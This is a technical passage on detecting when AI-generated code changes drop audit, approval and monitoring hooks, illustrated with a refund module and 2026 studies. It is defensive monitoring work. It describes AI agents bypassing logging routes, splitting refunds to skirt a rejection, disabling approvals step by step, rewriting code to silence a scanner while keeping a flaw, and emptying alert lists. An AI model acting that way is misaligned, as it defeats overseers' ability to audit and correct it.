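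The method is appealing for generated modules because it treats the program's source code as untrusted. An AI system could rewrite the refund code in any way, and a separate tool would put the hooks back from the specification. But the rules refer to functions by name, so a rule about the module's `refund` function would miss the batch route. A rule about `payments.refund`, which both routes call, would catch it. Neither rule would catch a module that sent its own network request to the payment service. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the rewriting tool and the runtime are trustworthy, and it does not cover tampering with the finished log.

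### What an auditor has to be able to answer

A log can be complete and still be of little use, if the specification asked for too little. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach after something has gone wrong, and work back to what the record must support. They arrive at five dimensions:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metrics |
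|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of required fields recoverable for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide. Delay between a violation and the time the record reveals it |
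| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain from the tool back to the person who started it. Average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale. Time needed to verify it |

The first two metrics matter most for comparing versions of a module. If R is the set of relevant actions and C the set of those with at least one recorded field, then

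action coverage rate = |C| / |R|,

record fidelity = the average, over the actions in C, of (required fields recovered) / (required fields).

Coverage rate and fidelity are both needed, because a bypass lowers the first and a degraded record lowers the second. For example, a log that records only "a tool ran" for each of a thousand actions has perfect coverage but almost no fidelity.

Both metrics depend on the inventory, since someone has to decide which actions belong in R. If the shop forgets to list gift cards among the actions its agent can take, unrecorded gift cards don't lower the coverage rate. Both metrics equal 1 by convention when R is empty, so a shop with no inventory would score perfectly on both.

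Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Suppose an employee rejects a $900 refund and the agent then issues ten refunds of $90, each below the approval limit. Even if every refund is recorded flawlessly, an auditor can't see that the agent worked around the rejection unless the rejection is recorded too. Nian and colleagues point out that their phase metric can't distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest marking when each phase begins and ends. In the shop's case, the rejection record partly serves this purpose.

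The integrity scale starts at 0, where anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry also includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. At level 3, the system signs the entries, and an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them. Signing an old log doesn't prove that its entries are original, because someone may have altered them before the signature.

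The framework calls a run auditable if it meets a threshold on seven of these metrics, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. They also haven't yet tried all five dimensions together on a deployed system. For payments, the coverage threshold should be 100%, since even one unrecorded refund could matter.

### When the approver's name goes missing

Suppose an AI system cleans up the refund code and drops the approver's name from the outcome record. After a similar cleanup, the approval service stores only the answer, "accepted". The shop makes 200 refunds that day, 40 of them above $100.

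Every refund still has a record, so the action coverage rate is 1. The outcome record has five required fields for a large refund and four for a small one, which needs no approver. Record fidelity is therefore

(160 × 1 + 40 × 4/5) / 200 = 0.96.

This looks like a minor loss. But suppose the shop has four policies to check:

- Every payment has a matching request.
- Every refund above $100 had an acceptance before the payment.
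- Every acceptance came from someone on the approver list.
- No employee approved a refund on their own order.

The shop can still tell from the record whether the first two policies were followed. It can't tell whether the other two were followed for any of the 40 large refunds, so the share of decidable policies falls from 100% to 50%. If an employee has been approving refunds to themselves, the shop can't find out from this record.

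Nian and colleagues prove the general point. Suppose a policy needs a set of fields F, and S is the set of steps in the run whose records could help to decide it. If some field in F is missing from the record of every step in S, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the system logs. This is because an auditor needs all of F from the records of S taken together, and more records with the same gap would not supply the missing field.

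The words "every step" matter because if the approval service had kept the name, an auditor could look it up there, and dropping it from the outcome record would do little harm. But the auditor would need the request ID to match the two records. If a rewrite dropped the ID too, the auditor might not be able to tell whether the policy was followed, even though the names were still on file.

The proposition also covers only the case where the field is missing from every step. If one of the 40 refunds still has its approver's name, the proposition no longer applies, but the other 39 still cannot be checked. A team should therefore apply the test to each refund separately, and do so before the new version goes live. Restoring the field in March does not make February's refunds checkable, whereas Garg and colleagues' unknowns can resolve as the log grows.

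### What standards and laws require

A team can start its inventory from the auditing controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. AU-3 requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. AU-5, which covers the inventory's last column, requires the organization to alert chosen staff when audit logging fails and to decide what else should happen. These controls would have led the shop to include an approver's name, though probably not the reason for a refund.

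The EU's AI Act is less specific. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The Act generally doesn't list the data to record, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises deriving it from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Its required fields include the people who verified the result, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*. This field is similar to the approver's name in the refund example.

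Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, which includes being able to override or stop it. An approval step is one way to provide this, but the Act doesn't prescribe a design. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to meet Article 12 where people and AI share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised, which such logs may not show. No court has settled whether this reading is right, but if it is, a log that records "accepted" without saying who accepted, or what they saw, could fall short of the law as well as the shop's own policies.

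Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed both through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These dates are fixed regardless of whether technical standards are ready.

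Judging by the examples of high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act*, a shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, but an agent that screens job applicants would not. Legal 500 reports that systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that lets an AI system keep rewriting an older product's harness should check whether those rewrites count as a significant design change.

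### Moving, merging and retiring hooks

An inventory shouldn't prevent developers from changing hooks. They sometimes have good reasons to do so, and few people will support a check for long if it flags every change. The useful comparison is between the new version and the baseline, the last version whose hooks people reviewed and accepted.

Moving a hook is the easiest case. If the payment gateway rather than the refund module sends the monitor event, the trace properties can all stay true, because they don't specify which code sends it. The inventory stays the same, and an ordinary code review is enough. The reviewer needs to check the event's fields, since the gateway may lack some of the data the module had.

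Merging records needs more care. Replacing the request and outcome records with one record written after the payment would save a write, but a crash between the payment and that record would leave no trace of the refund. The property that requires a record before each payment correctly rules out this change. One record can cover a batch of fifty refunds if it lists every request ID, order, amount and reason, and if it reaches the log before the first payment.

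A practical way to check a merged or reformatted log is to write a query that rebuilds the old records from the new ones. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues do this for OpenMRS, whose log entries they split across several database tables. A short query joins the tables and returns exactly the information that the specification calls for. Their theory also has a weaker condition called monotonicity: if one log has more information than another, it must still have at least as much after both are converted. Monotonicity alone isn't enough here, because a conversion that deletes the approver's name from every record satisfies it, but no query can recover the name.

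A team can retire a hook when the effect it guards is no longer possible, for example after the shop revokes the agent's access to payments. It may also retire a field for privacy reasons. If customers mention their illnesses when they ask for refunds, the shop could replace the free-text reason with a code such as "damaged" or "late". Before it does, someone should check that each policy is still decidable.

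When a change alters the inventory, the person who signs for it should be someone who relies on the hook. For the outcome record that is the head of finance, and for the monitor event it is whoever answers the alerts. The developer who wants faster refunds has an interest in the result, and so, in effect, does an automated search that selects for speed. Either can propose the change. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a format that keeps the request and the authorization apart. Each version of a harness comes with a list of the parts that may change and the parts that may not, and each significant change gets an entry with the old and new values, who requested it, who authorized it, how long it applies and whether anyone has reversed it. An entry for the shop might read:

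```
hook:           reason field in the refund request record
old value:      customer's own words
new value:      one of eight reason codes
requested by:   coding agent, pull request 812
authorized by:  head of finance
in force:       from March 1, no end date
reversed:       no
```

The time limit helps in emergencies. If the monitor breaks on a busy day, the duty manager might allow refunds without it until midnight. After midnight, a program can check that the exemption has ended.

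Gertler and colleagues also describe how a series of small edits can add up to a serious loss, which they call "progressive envelope degradation". In their example, an agent edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval step for that tool. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it might accept the first two steps. Comparing each version with the baseline shows all the changes together. Each change that someone signs off on becomes part of the baseline, so the people who rely on the hooks should also reread the whole inventory from time to time.

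An agent that can disable an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the change record. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the entries stored where the agent can't write, and regularly compared with the running configuration. In their worked example, which is based on public documentation, Claude Code does not produce such a record itself. A team could piece together part of one from code diffs, session logs and permission events, but would have to build the rest.

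## Reading the code for paths that skip a hook

Static checking means examining a program without running it. A scan takes seconds, so a team can repeat it for every change an AI system proposes, and it covers code that the tests never run. The simplest scan compares the text of the new version with the baseline. Stronger scans work out the routes through the program and report any route that reaches an effect without going through its hook.

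### Comparing the new version with the baseline

Many of the ways to lose a hook leave a recognizable difference between the two versions. For the shop, a comparison program could flag these:

| Difference from the baseline | Example | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hook call | No `monitor.send` after the payment | Bypass |
| New call to an effect | A second `payments.refund` | Bypass |
| Lower log level | Audit records change from INFO to DEBUG, and the server stores only INFO and above | Silence |
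| Swallowed exception | `except Exception: pass` around `audit.write` | Silence |
| Empty recipient list | `alert_recipients: []` | Silence |
| Changed default | An approval request that nobody answers within an hour now counts as accepted | Silence |
| Added sampling | The monitor gets one event in twenty | Degrade |
| Dropped field | `audit.write("refund_done", order)` | Degrade |

Text patterns are enough for several of these rules. With the patterns that Ouatiti and colleagues used, a program could report a log message that has moved from INFO to DEBUG. The shop's own functions need a pattern of their own:

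```
(audit|monitor|approvals)\.(write|send|wait)\(
```

This check finds four hook calls in the refund module both before and after the coding agent added the batch route, so the rule about missing hook calls raises no alarm. The number of calls to `payments.refund` rises from one to two, which does raise an alarm. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend running fixed checks of this general kind automatically and blocking code that fails them.

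Configuration needs the same treatment, because recipient lists, sampling rates and log levels are often stored in settings files. Deleting a line can matter as much as changing it if the program then falls back on a default. The comparison should use the final values, after all defaults and overrides, not just the text of the files.

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) measured how often AI repairs break working security settings in Terraform files, which describe a company's cloud servers and storage. A scanner checked each file for settings such as encryption and logging, a language model tried to fix the reported errors, and the loop ran up to five times. In 24.8% of 4,440 repair steps, at least one check that had passed for some part of the file failed for some part afterwards. The figure is 5.2% if we count only checks that passed everywhere before the repair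 and failed everywhere after it.

Agyekum and Santos think most of the gap comes from the looser count, which also includes files where one part had always failed the check. But the strict count would miss the shop's batch route, because another route to the payment still has its records. Comparing each route separately avoids both errors.

Logging accounted for 38 of the 282 strict regressions. The model had restructured the file in 68% of the steps with a strict regression, and only 8% were plain deletions of a security setting. A lost hook may therefore be part of a large rewrite, where a reviewer can easily miss it. The models date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date.

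Swallowed exceptions need particular attention. A program raises an exception when a step fails, and code swallows the exception by catching it and carrying on. If the refund module swallows errors from `audit.write`, it pays refunds without recording them whenever the log is down. Tests seldom reveal this kind of fault. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), tests missed 81% of the lines that agents added inside Python's exception-handling blocks.

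*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) presents a scanner for code that hides failures. Its rules cover audit records that are lost without stopping the program, flags that switch off safeguards, and swallowed exceptions. Parris ran it on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The scanner flagged exception handling 263 times in the agents' files and 185 times in the human ones. Some of these matches may not be faults, because some errors are safe to ignore. The human files had more matches for unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80), so the agents' code wasn't worse in every category.

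Checking only the changed lines can miss a hook that should have been added elsewhere. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) has seven test cases built from real fixes for access-control flaws, each missing only the code that enforces the restriction. In all seven, the missing code belongs outside the changed lines, and in two the evidence is in files that the change doesn't touch. To find such gaps, a checker has to follow the program from one function to the next.

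### Every path from the entry to the effect

A control-flow graph has a node for each step in a function and an arrow from each step to every step that can come next. A call graph has a node for each function and an arrow to every function it calls. Joined together, they form a map of the routes through a module. For the refund module with its batch route, leaving out errors for now, the map looks like this:

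```
entry               -> refund, refund_batch
refund              -> request record
request record      -> amount above $100?
amount above $100?  -> approval (yes), payment A (no)
approval            -> payment A
payment A           -> outcome record
outcome record      -> monitor event
monitor event       -> exit
refund_batch        -> payment B
payment B           -> exit
```

A hook dominates an effect if every path from the entry to the effect passes through the hook. This is how the code can guarantee a property such as "a request record before every payment". To check for dominance, a reviewer can delete the hook from the control-flow graph and see whether the effect is still reachable from the entry. If it is, some path skips the hook. This is faster than listing all the paths, which is impossible if the code has loops.

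```
unguarded(graph, entry, hook, effects):
    delete every node for the hook from the graph
    reached = all nodes that a search from the entry finds
    for each effect in effects:
        if the effect is in reached:
            report the path that led to it
```

With the request record deleted, the search reaches `refund`, `refund_batch`, payment B and the exit. It doesn't reach payment A, because the only path to it went through the deleted node. The check reports one path, from the entry through `refund_batch` to payment B. If the coding agent rewrote the batch route to call `refund` for each item, payment B would disappear from the graph and the module would pass.

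Deleting the approval step leaves payment A reachable through the "no" arrow, which is correct for small refunds. For refunds above $100, the checker should also delete that arrow, which leaves only payment B reachable. If a later rewrite raises the limit in the code to $1,000, a $900 refund could take the "no" arrow. The checker must then leave the arrow in place, and it will report payment A as well as payment B.

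Loops also complicate the check. A module could write one request record and then make fifty payments in a loop. The record dominates the payment, since the program can't reach the first payment without it, but the other forty-nine may have no record. To detect this, the checker can start a second search at the payment and see whether any path leads back there without passing the hook. If so, a person has to decide whether the one record properly lists all fifty payments.

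A search that starts only from functions already in use will miss `refund_batch` if no other code calls it yet, so it is safer to count every function that outside code could call as an entry. The checker also has to treat `run_in_parallel` as calling the small function passed to it, because that function contains the payment call.

Repeating the whole analysis for every change can take a lot of compute on a large program, especially if a language model does the reading. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which looks for missing access control in web applications, reuses its earlier verdict on a route if neither the files behind that route nor the files they import have changed. A team that does the same for hooks should also check whether the configuration files have changed.

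### When the hook is there but does not protect

A hook can dominate an effect and still fail to guard it. Here the approval call comes before every large payment, but a rejection has no effect:

```
try:
    approver = approvals.wait(order, amount, reason)
except Exception:
    approver = None        # a rejection ends up here
result = payments.refund(order, amount)
```

In the refund module, `approvals.wait` raises an error on rejection. This version catches the error and pays anyway. To find this kind of fault, the checker should delete only the arrow that the program follows after an acceptance, and keep the approval node and its error arrow. If the search still reaches the payment, the program can pay without an acceptance.

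The approval must also be for the refund that is paid. *Beyond Sensitive APIs* (2026), which looks for access-control flaws in Android software, evaluates each check for coverage and sufficiency. A check covers an operation only if it restricts that operation on the same data, and it is sufficient only if an attacker can't forge or control the authority behind it. An approval for $50 doesn't cover a payment of $900. An approval that the agent can grant itself covers the payment but isn't sufficient. Checking coverage means tracing the values through the code to confirm that `amount` doesn't change between the approval and the payment.

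*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies the delete-and-search method to workflows built in four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. Its program automatically extracts the graph from the framework, deletes the human steps and reports any remaining path to a sensitive tool. The structural checks are fast, taking about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues also wrote 18 sample workflows, 10 of which had no human step. They put typical faults in the samples on purpose, so the result shows what the program can detect rather than how common the problem is. They also concede that some of the 10 may not need a human step.

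Agentproof can misidentify which steps involve a person. In LangGraph, it looks for "human" in the step's name, so it would miss a real approval step called `manager_signoff` but count a step called `human_review` even if that step accepted everything. A coding agent could therefore change the verdict by renaming steps, without changing what the workflow does. It is safer for developers to mark the approval steps explicitly, which Xavier and colleagues consider the most reliable option, and to keep those marks outside the files that the coding agent can edit.

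### Records that come after the effect

The outcome record comes after the payment, so it must post-dominate the payment rather than dominate it. This means every path from the payment to the exit must pass through the outcome record. The same search can check this if it starts at the payment and looks for the exit, with the outcome record deleted. On the map above, payment A passes and payment B fails.

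Exceptions change the result for payment A. Almost any call can raise an error, and an uncaught error ends the function. If the payment provider sends the money but its reply times out, `payments.refund` raises an error, and the module never writes the outcome record or sends the monitor event. The monitor event is also lost if the log is down, because an error from the second `audit.write` ends the function before `monitor.send` runs. Once the graph has arrows for these errors, neither hook post-dominates payment A, so even the original module fails the check.

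A rewrite can fix the outcome record by handling the error:

```
try:
    result = payments.refund(order, amount)
except Exception as error:
    audit.write("refund_unclear", order, amount, approver, error)
    raise
audit.write("refund_done", order, amount, approver, result.id)
```

The module now tries to write a record whether or not the provider replies. After an error it uses a different label, because the customer may or may not have received the money. The final `raise` passes the error on to the rest of the program.

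Post-dominance shows only that the program will try to write the record. The log may be down, or the server may lose power between the payment and the record. In either case, finance still has the request record to follow up.

Adding an arrow for every possible error would produce too many alarms. A reasonable compromise is to add arrows only for calls that leave the program, such as those to the payment provider, the log and the monitor, because these are the most likely to fail for reasons outside the module.

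Agentproof can also check rules of the form "after a, b must follow", such as a rule that a record must follow each payment. As Agentproof defines it, this rule fails if a second payment happens before the first is recorded, so a single payment with no record might pass. A variant that requires b within a maximum number of steps is safer. One of the sample rules requires an approval after a deployment, when the new software is already running. For approvals, the property to check is dominance, which means that every path to the action passes through the approval first.

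### Linters and scanners

Static scanners for agents mostly look for faults other than skipped hooks. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several scanners for problems such as privacy leaks and missing sandboxes, and presents its own for agents that get stuck in costly loops.

The closest existing tool for finding lost hooks is a small linter, a program that enforces coding rules, from Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026). Khan found that the approval steps in several agent frameworks let other actions go ahead during the pause for approval, and built a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. A wrapper around each tool requests permission from the gate. The linter takes a list of registered effects and flags any call to them made outside the wrapper.

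For the shop, the registered effect would be `payments.refund` and the wrapper would be `refund`. The linter should then flag the call in the batch route. This rule is cruder than dominance but much easier to apply, because it requires no graph. It also leaves less to review, since if all payments go through `refund`, people only have to check that one function contains the right hooks in the right order. The linter won't detect if someone deletes the hooks inside `refund` itself, so a team also needs the baseline comparison or the dominance check.

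Khan describes the linter as a best-effort aid against accidental bypass. He ranks it below operating-system rules that block unregistered routes while the program runs, and he recommends relying on the wrapper and linter only where such rules are unavailable.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a much broader scanner with 57 rules. Some rules trace untrusted input, such as model output, to check whether it can reach a dangerous operation like running a shell command. Others look for exposed passwords, or for excessive permissions in the configuration of MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. One rule detects when an MCP configuration no longer matches its baseline.

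On the researchers' own benchmark of 42 vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, found 11 and 10 with no false alarms. Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, fast enough to run on every change. But it follows data only within a single function, so it could not trace an amount from the function that approves it to the one that pays it. It also handles mainly Python, and checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by simple text matching.

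Nian and colleagues, who include all three developers of Agent Audit, report a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 findings, and the scanner rated 269 of them critical. About 64% fell under tool misuse, where a tool accepts input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these security findings don't measure auditability directly. They argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible because an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to alter the log. But a project could validate every input and keep no audit log, or keep an excellent log of actions that attackers can trigger. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and some of the rest may be false alarms. The total is therefore a rough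 proxy for missing hooks, and a team can't use it to decide whether a particular rewrite kept them.

A compiler can enforce a stricter rule than any of these scanners. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model writes pieces of code inside a larger program, and the compiler rejects any piece that uses something the surrounding program hasn't made available, such as a network call. The model gets the error message and tries again, up to a set limit. With this setup, the shop could give the generated code access to `refund` but not to the payment client, and the batch route would not compile. The harness has to be written in a language with this kind of compiler, though, and the refund module is in ordinary Python, which has no equivalent.

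### What a reader of code cannot see

Static checks work best when the code names the functions it calls. With dynamic dispatch, the program picks the function while it is running:

```
getattr(payments, action)(order, amount)    # action could be "refund"
```

A linter that looks for `payments.refund` finds nothing here, and Khan's linter misses such cases too. Run-time patching causes a similar problem, because a program can replace a function while it is running. The line that calls `audit.write` then looks the same but may no longer write to the log.

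Third-party code can also hide effects. If the shop uses a library to book return shipments, that library might itself email the customer. The module contains only a call to book a shipment, so a checker that doesn't look inside the library will miss the email.

No check can protect an effect that nobody has registered, such as gift cards that the shop forgot to list. Before *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) claims that nothing can bypass a control, its map must include every reachable path with an equivalent effect, and a trusted component must control each one. For the shop, these paths would include a refund through a second payment provider or a direct request to the first one. The paper's tests found 11 bypasses, all on paths that it had excluded from the claim.

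Some facts are not in the source code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, recommends recording tool calls, permission decisions and network destinations during typical runs and using those records to sort the static findings. For example, a recorded connection to an unfamiliar payment address could reveal an effect missing from the shop's list.

### When an alert disappears

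When a scanner's alert disappears after a code change, developers often assume that the change fixed the problem. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) tested this assumption on CodeQL, the scanner behind GitHub's code scanning. CodeQL traces untrusted data through a program to dangerous operations.

Cao and colleagues started with 172 CodeQL alerts for real vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. For each one, they asked a language model to rewrite a function so that the change looked like routine maintenance and kept the flaw, but no longer triggered the alert. They gave the model the contents of the alert but no information about CodeQL's internals. With three attempts per alert, the model succeeded for 26.2% of the alerts. The researchers checked by hand that the flaws were still there. When they asked the same model only to make the functions more readable,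 without mentioning the alert, none of the 172 alerts disappeared.

Ordinary refactoring therefore seems unlikely to hide a problem from the scanner by accident, although this result is consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. The danger comes from an author who is trying to clear the alert. That includes an AI system that keeps editing until the scan is clean, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Switching scanners would help only partly, because 53% of the successful rewrites that all three tested scanners could have caught escaped all three.

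The experiment concerned security flaws, so the 26.2% doesn't carry over to lost hooks. But a hook checker that reports only the bypasses it can trace would have the same weakness, because it gives no alert for code it can't follow. A team can instead make the checker fail any module with a call it can't resolve, until the author rewrites the call or a person accepts it. Generated modules seldom need dynamic dispatch or run-time patching near a payment, so the extra alarms should be manageable. An author could still get past the checker with a call that looks like a hook but does nothing. Such a call is easier to detect by running the module and looking for the expected record.

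## Running the module and comparing its actions with its records

The central run-time test compares a module's actions with its records. A team runs the baseline and the new version on the same tasks, gets a list of the effects from a source the module cannot write to, and matches each effect with its audit records and monitor events.

### Who writes the list of effects

The list of refunds can come from the payment provider. Providers commonly offer a test mode that processes and lists requests without moving real money. The list of emails can come from the mail gateway, and the list of file changes can come from a process outside the agent's sandbox that watches the disk.

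The module's own log is not enough to establish how many events it should contain. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, warns against estimating the number of expected events only from recorded events, because any unrecorded event is then missing from the denominator too.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compares the problem with financial auditing, where auditors trace outside documents into the company's books to see what is missing. In an invented case, a firm's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification. The log contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. Zhao notes that a person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the agent left an email out of its log. In a test, a team can avoid this doubt by giving the module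 a payment credential that nobody else uses.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well an outside list works. They ran each coding harness in a sandbox that kept a separate ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A program then compared this ledger with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the ledger is an omission, and an entry found only in the record is a fabrication or a rewrite.

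Dai and colleagues fixed the matching rules in advance for one set of runs, and the program found 64 of the 66 planted alterations. The check for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Reading the record alone worked much less well. On another set of altered records, the best model reader found about half of the alterations and a human panel found 37%. Sealing the record did not help when a harness wrote false records as it ran, since its own hash chain verified all 28.

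The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls had no effects, so checking effects alone would not have revealed the gaps, but an auditor might still want to know what the agent tried to do.

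Most teams will have to build the outside list themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

### Matching one by one

The totals can match by accident even when some actions have no record. If a module makes 200 refunds, writes no record for 30 of them and writes two records each for another 30, the shop would count 200 payments and 200 records.

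The shop can avoid this by matching on the payment ID, which the provider assigns and the outcome record contains:

```
for each payment p in the provider's list:
    found = outcome records with p's payment ID
    if found is empty:              report a missing record
    if found has more than one:     report a duplicate
    if order or amount differs:     report a wrong record
for each outcome record r:
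    if no payment has r's ID:       report a false record
```

The same loop works for monitor events if the shop collects them where the monitor receives them rather than where the module sends them.

Allowing each ledger entry to match only once also catches fabricated entries that copy genuine ones. Dai and colleagues gave a model their matching rules and asked it to get fabricated entries past the program. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but the program accepted all 35 that copied a genuine entry, because it checked only whether the ledger contained that text. A stricter version, in which each ledger entry can match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the model had been told about the change.

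The list should contain the effects of calls rather than the calls themselves. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes never succeeded. A program that counts requests would treat those 40 as done. With payments, a call can also time out after the money has gone, so a completed payment can look like a failed one. Checking the provider's list of payments catches both errors.

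Running the baseline shows which gaps are new. If both versions miss the same record, the fault is either old or in the test. Matching each version's effects with its own records is more useful than comparing the two logs line by line, because a language model may handle the same task differently each time, so the number of refunds can differ even when no hook has been lost. The shop can also remove the model's variation by calling the module directly with a fixed set of refund requests.

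### How HarnessAudit gathers its evidence

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessAudit, a testing framework that gathers evidence in a similar way. It uses 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and e-commerce, to check whether agents stay within their permissions as they work.

Before a run, a task file sets up mock services with fixed starting data, gives each agent its tools, and generates scoring rules that the agents never see. During the run, the framework logs tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents. It also takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run. Scoring begins only after the run ends. In seven of the fields, the mock services use a small database, and its final contents are part of the evidence. The software engineering tasks use real files, which the scoring program can inspect and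 test.

Liu and colleagues score three kinds of boundary: which tools an agent uses, which resources it accesses, and what information it passes on. Each score starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for a minor violation and 0.30 for a serious one, down to a minimum of 0. They tested ten combinations of harness and model, by default with one run per task. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task completion score, 0.82, but its average boundary score was 0.43. The OpenClaw harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for boundaries. Most combinations scored lowest on resources. Agents often chose a reasonable tool and then used it on the wrong record.

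HarnessAudit scores crossed boundaries, not missing records, so these numbers don't measure how often hooks disappear. Its evidence is also not fully independent of the harness, because the list of tool calls for Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw comes from the harness's own session logs. SWE-agent's gaps show how such logs can be incomplete. The database is stronger evidence because it contains the changes whether or not the logs record them.

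A team could adapt this design by matching every database change with an audit record. The team would need a full list of changes, because two snapshots show only the net difference. For example, if a module pays a refund and then reverses it between snapshots, both show the same balance.

### Two hundred test refunds

Suppose the shop sends 200 refund requests through the new version of its module in the provider's test mode. Thirty go through the batch route. Forty are for more than $100, and ten of those are in the batch. The results are as follows:

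| Route | Refunds | With an outcome record | Above $100 | With an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 170 | 170 | 30 | 30 |
| Batch | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 200 | 170 | 40 | 30 |

The action coverage rate is 85% (170 of 200). Of the 40 refunds that need approval, 30 (75%) have it. The monitor also received only 170 events. With the same requests, the baseline makes all 200 refunds through the single route and scores 100% on each measure. If the shop had taken its list of refunds from the module's log, it would have found 170 refunds with 170 records and reported full coverage for the new version too.

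The 85% depends heavily on the mix of test requests. If only two of the 200 were batch refunds, the same module would score 99%, which sounds almost acceptable. Separate figures for each route, 100% and 0%, are more useful because they show that the fault is in the batch route, which never writes a record.

If the rewrite also drops the request ID from the outcome record, record fidelity falls to 4/5 (80%) for the 30 recorded refunds above $100 and to 3/4 (75%) for the small ones. The batch refunds have no records, so they don't affect either figure.

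### Routes that random tests seldom reach

A clean result on 200 random requests can still miss a rare route. If the module uses a route in 1% of cases, the chance that none of the 200 requests reaches it is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. For a route used once in 1,000 cases, the chance is 82%. A team needs 299 random requests for a 95% chance of reaching the 1% route at least once, and almost 3,000 for the rarer one.

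The 3/n rule from the discussion of how often hooks disappear applies here too. If the shop checks 200 refunds and finds no missing records, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of missing records is below about 1.5%. If it makes 10,000 refunds a month, up to about 150 a month could still go unrecorded.

Even this bound holds only if the test requests resemble real ones. The shop's batch route handles refunds that pile up at the end of the day. A test that sends one request at a time and waits for each result may never trigger that route, however many requests it sends.

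Path coverage helps by showing which routes the tests have used. The static map of the module lists the routes that lead to a payment, and a coverage tool records which branches ran. The shop can then write a targeted test for each route that no test has reached. One well-chosen request does the work of 299 random ones if the team knows what triggers the route. For the refund module, useful cases include:

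- refunds of exactly $100 and of one cent more
- a batch that mixes small and large refunds
- a refund that an employee rejects
- a payment that times out and that the agent then retries
- two refunds of the same amount on one order.

Running every line is not enough, because a hook may be skipped only when two conditions occur together. A rewrite might handle large refunds and retries correctly on their own, but skip the outcome record when it retries a large refund. Ten independent yes-or-no branches produce 1,024 combinations, and loops add more. A team can't test them all, so it should start with the combinations that end in an effect and involve code the new version changed.

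### Following an alert to its reader

Matching can show that an event reached the monitor, but not that anyone saw the alert. To test this, the shop can send a marked event through the whole chain. It might refund $1 to a test account with details the fraud monitor should flag, then confirm that the duty manager receives an alert with that refund's number. The test should use the real recipient list and alert settings, since these are often what has changed.

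This test would have failed in the OpenAI case where an agent emptied the recipient lists, even though the monitor was still saving its findings.

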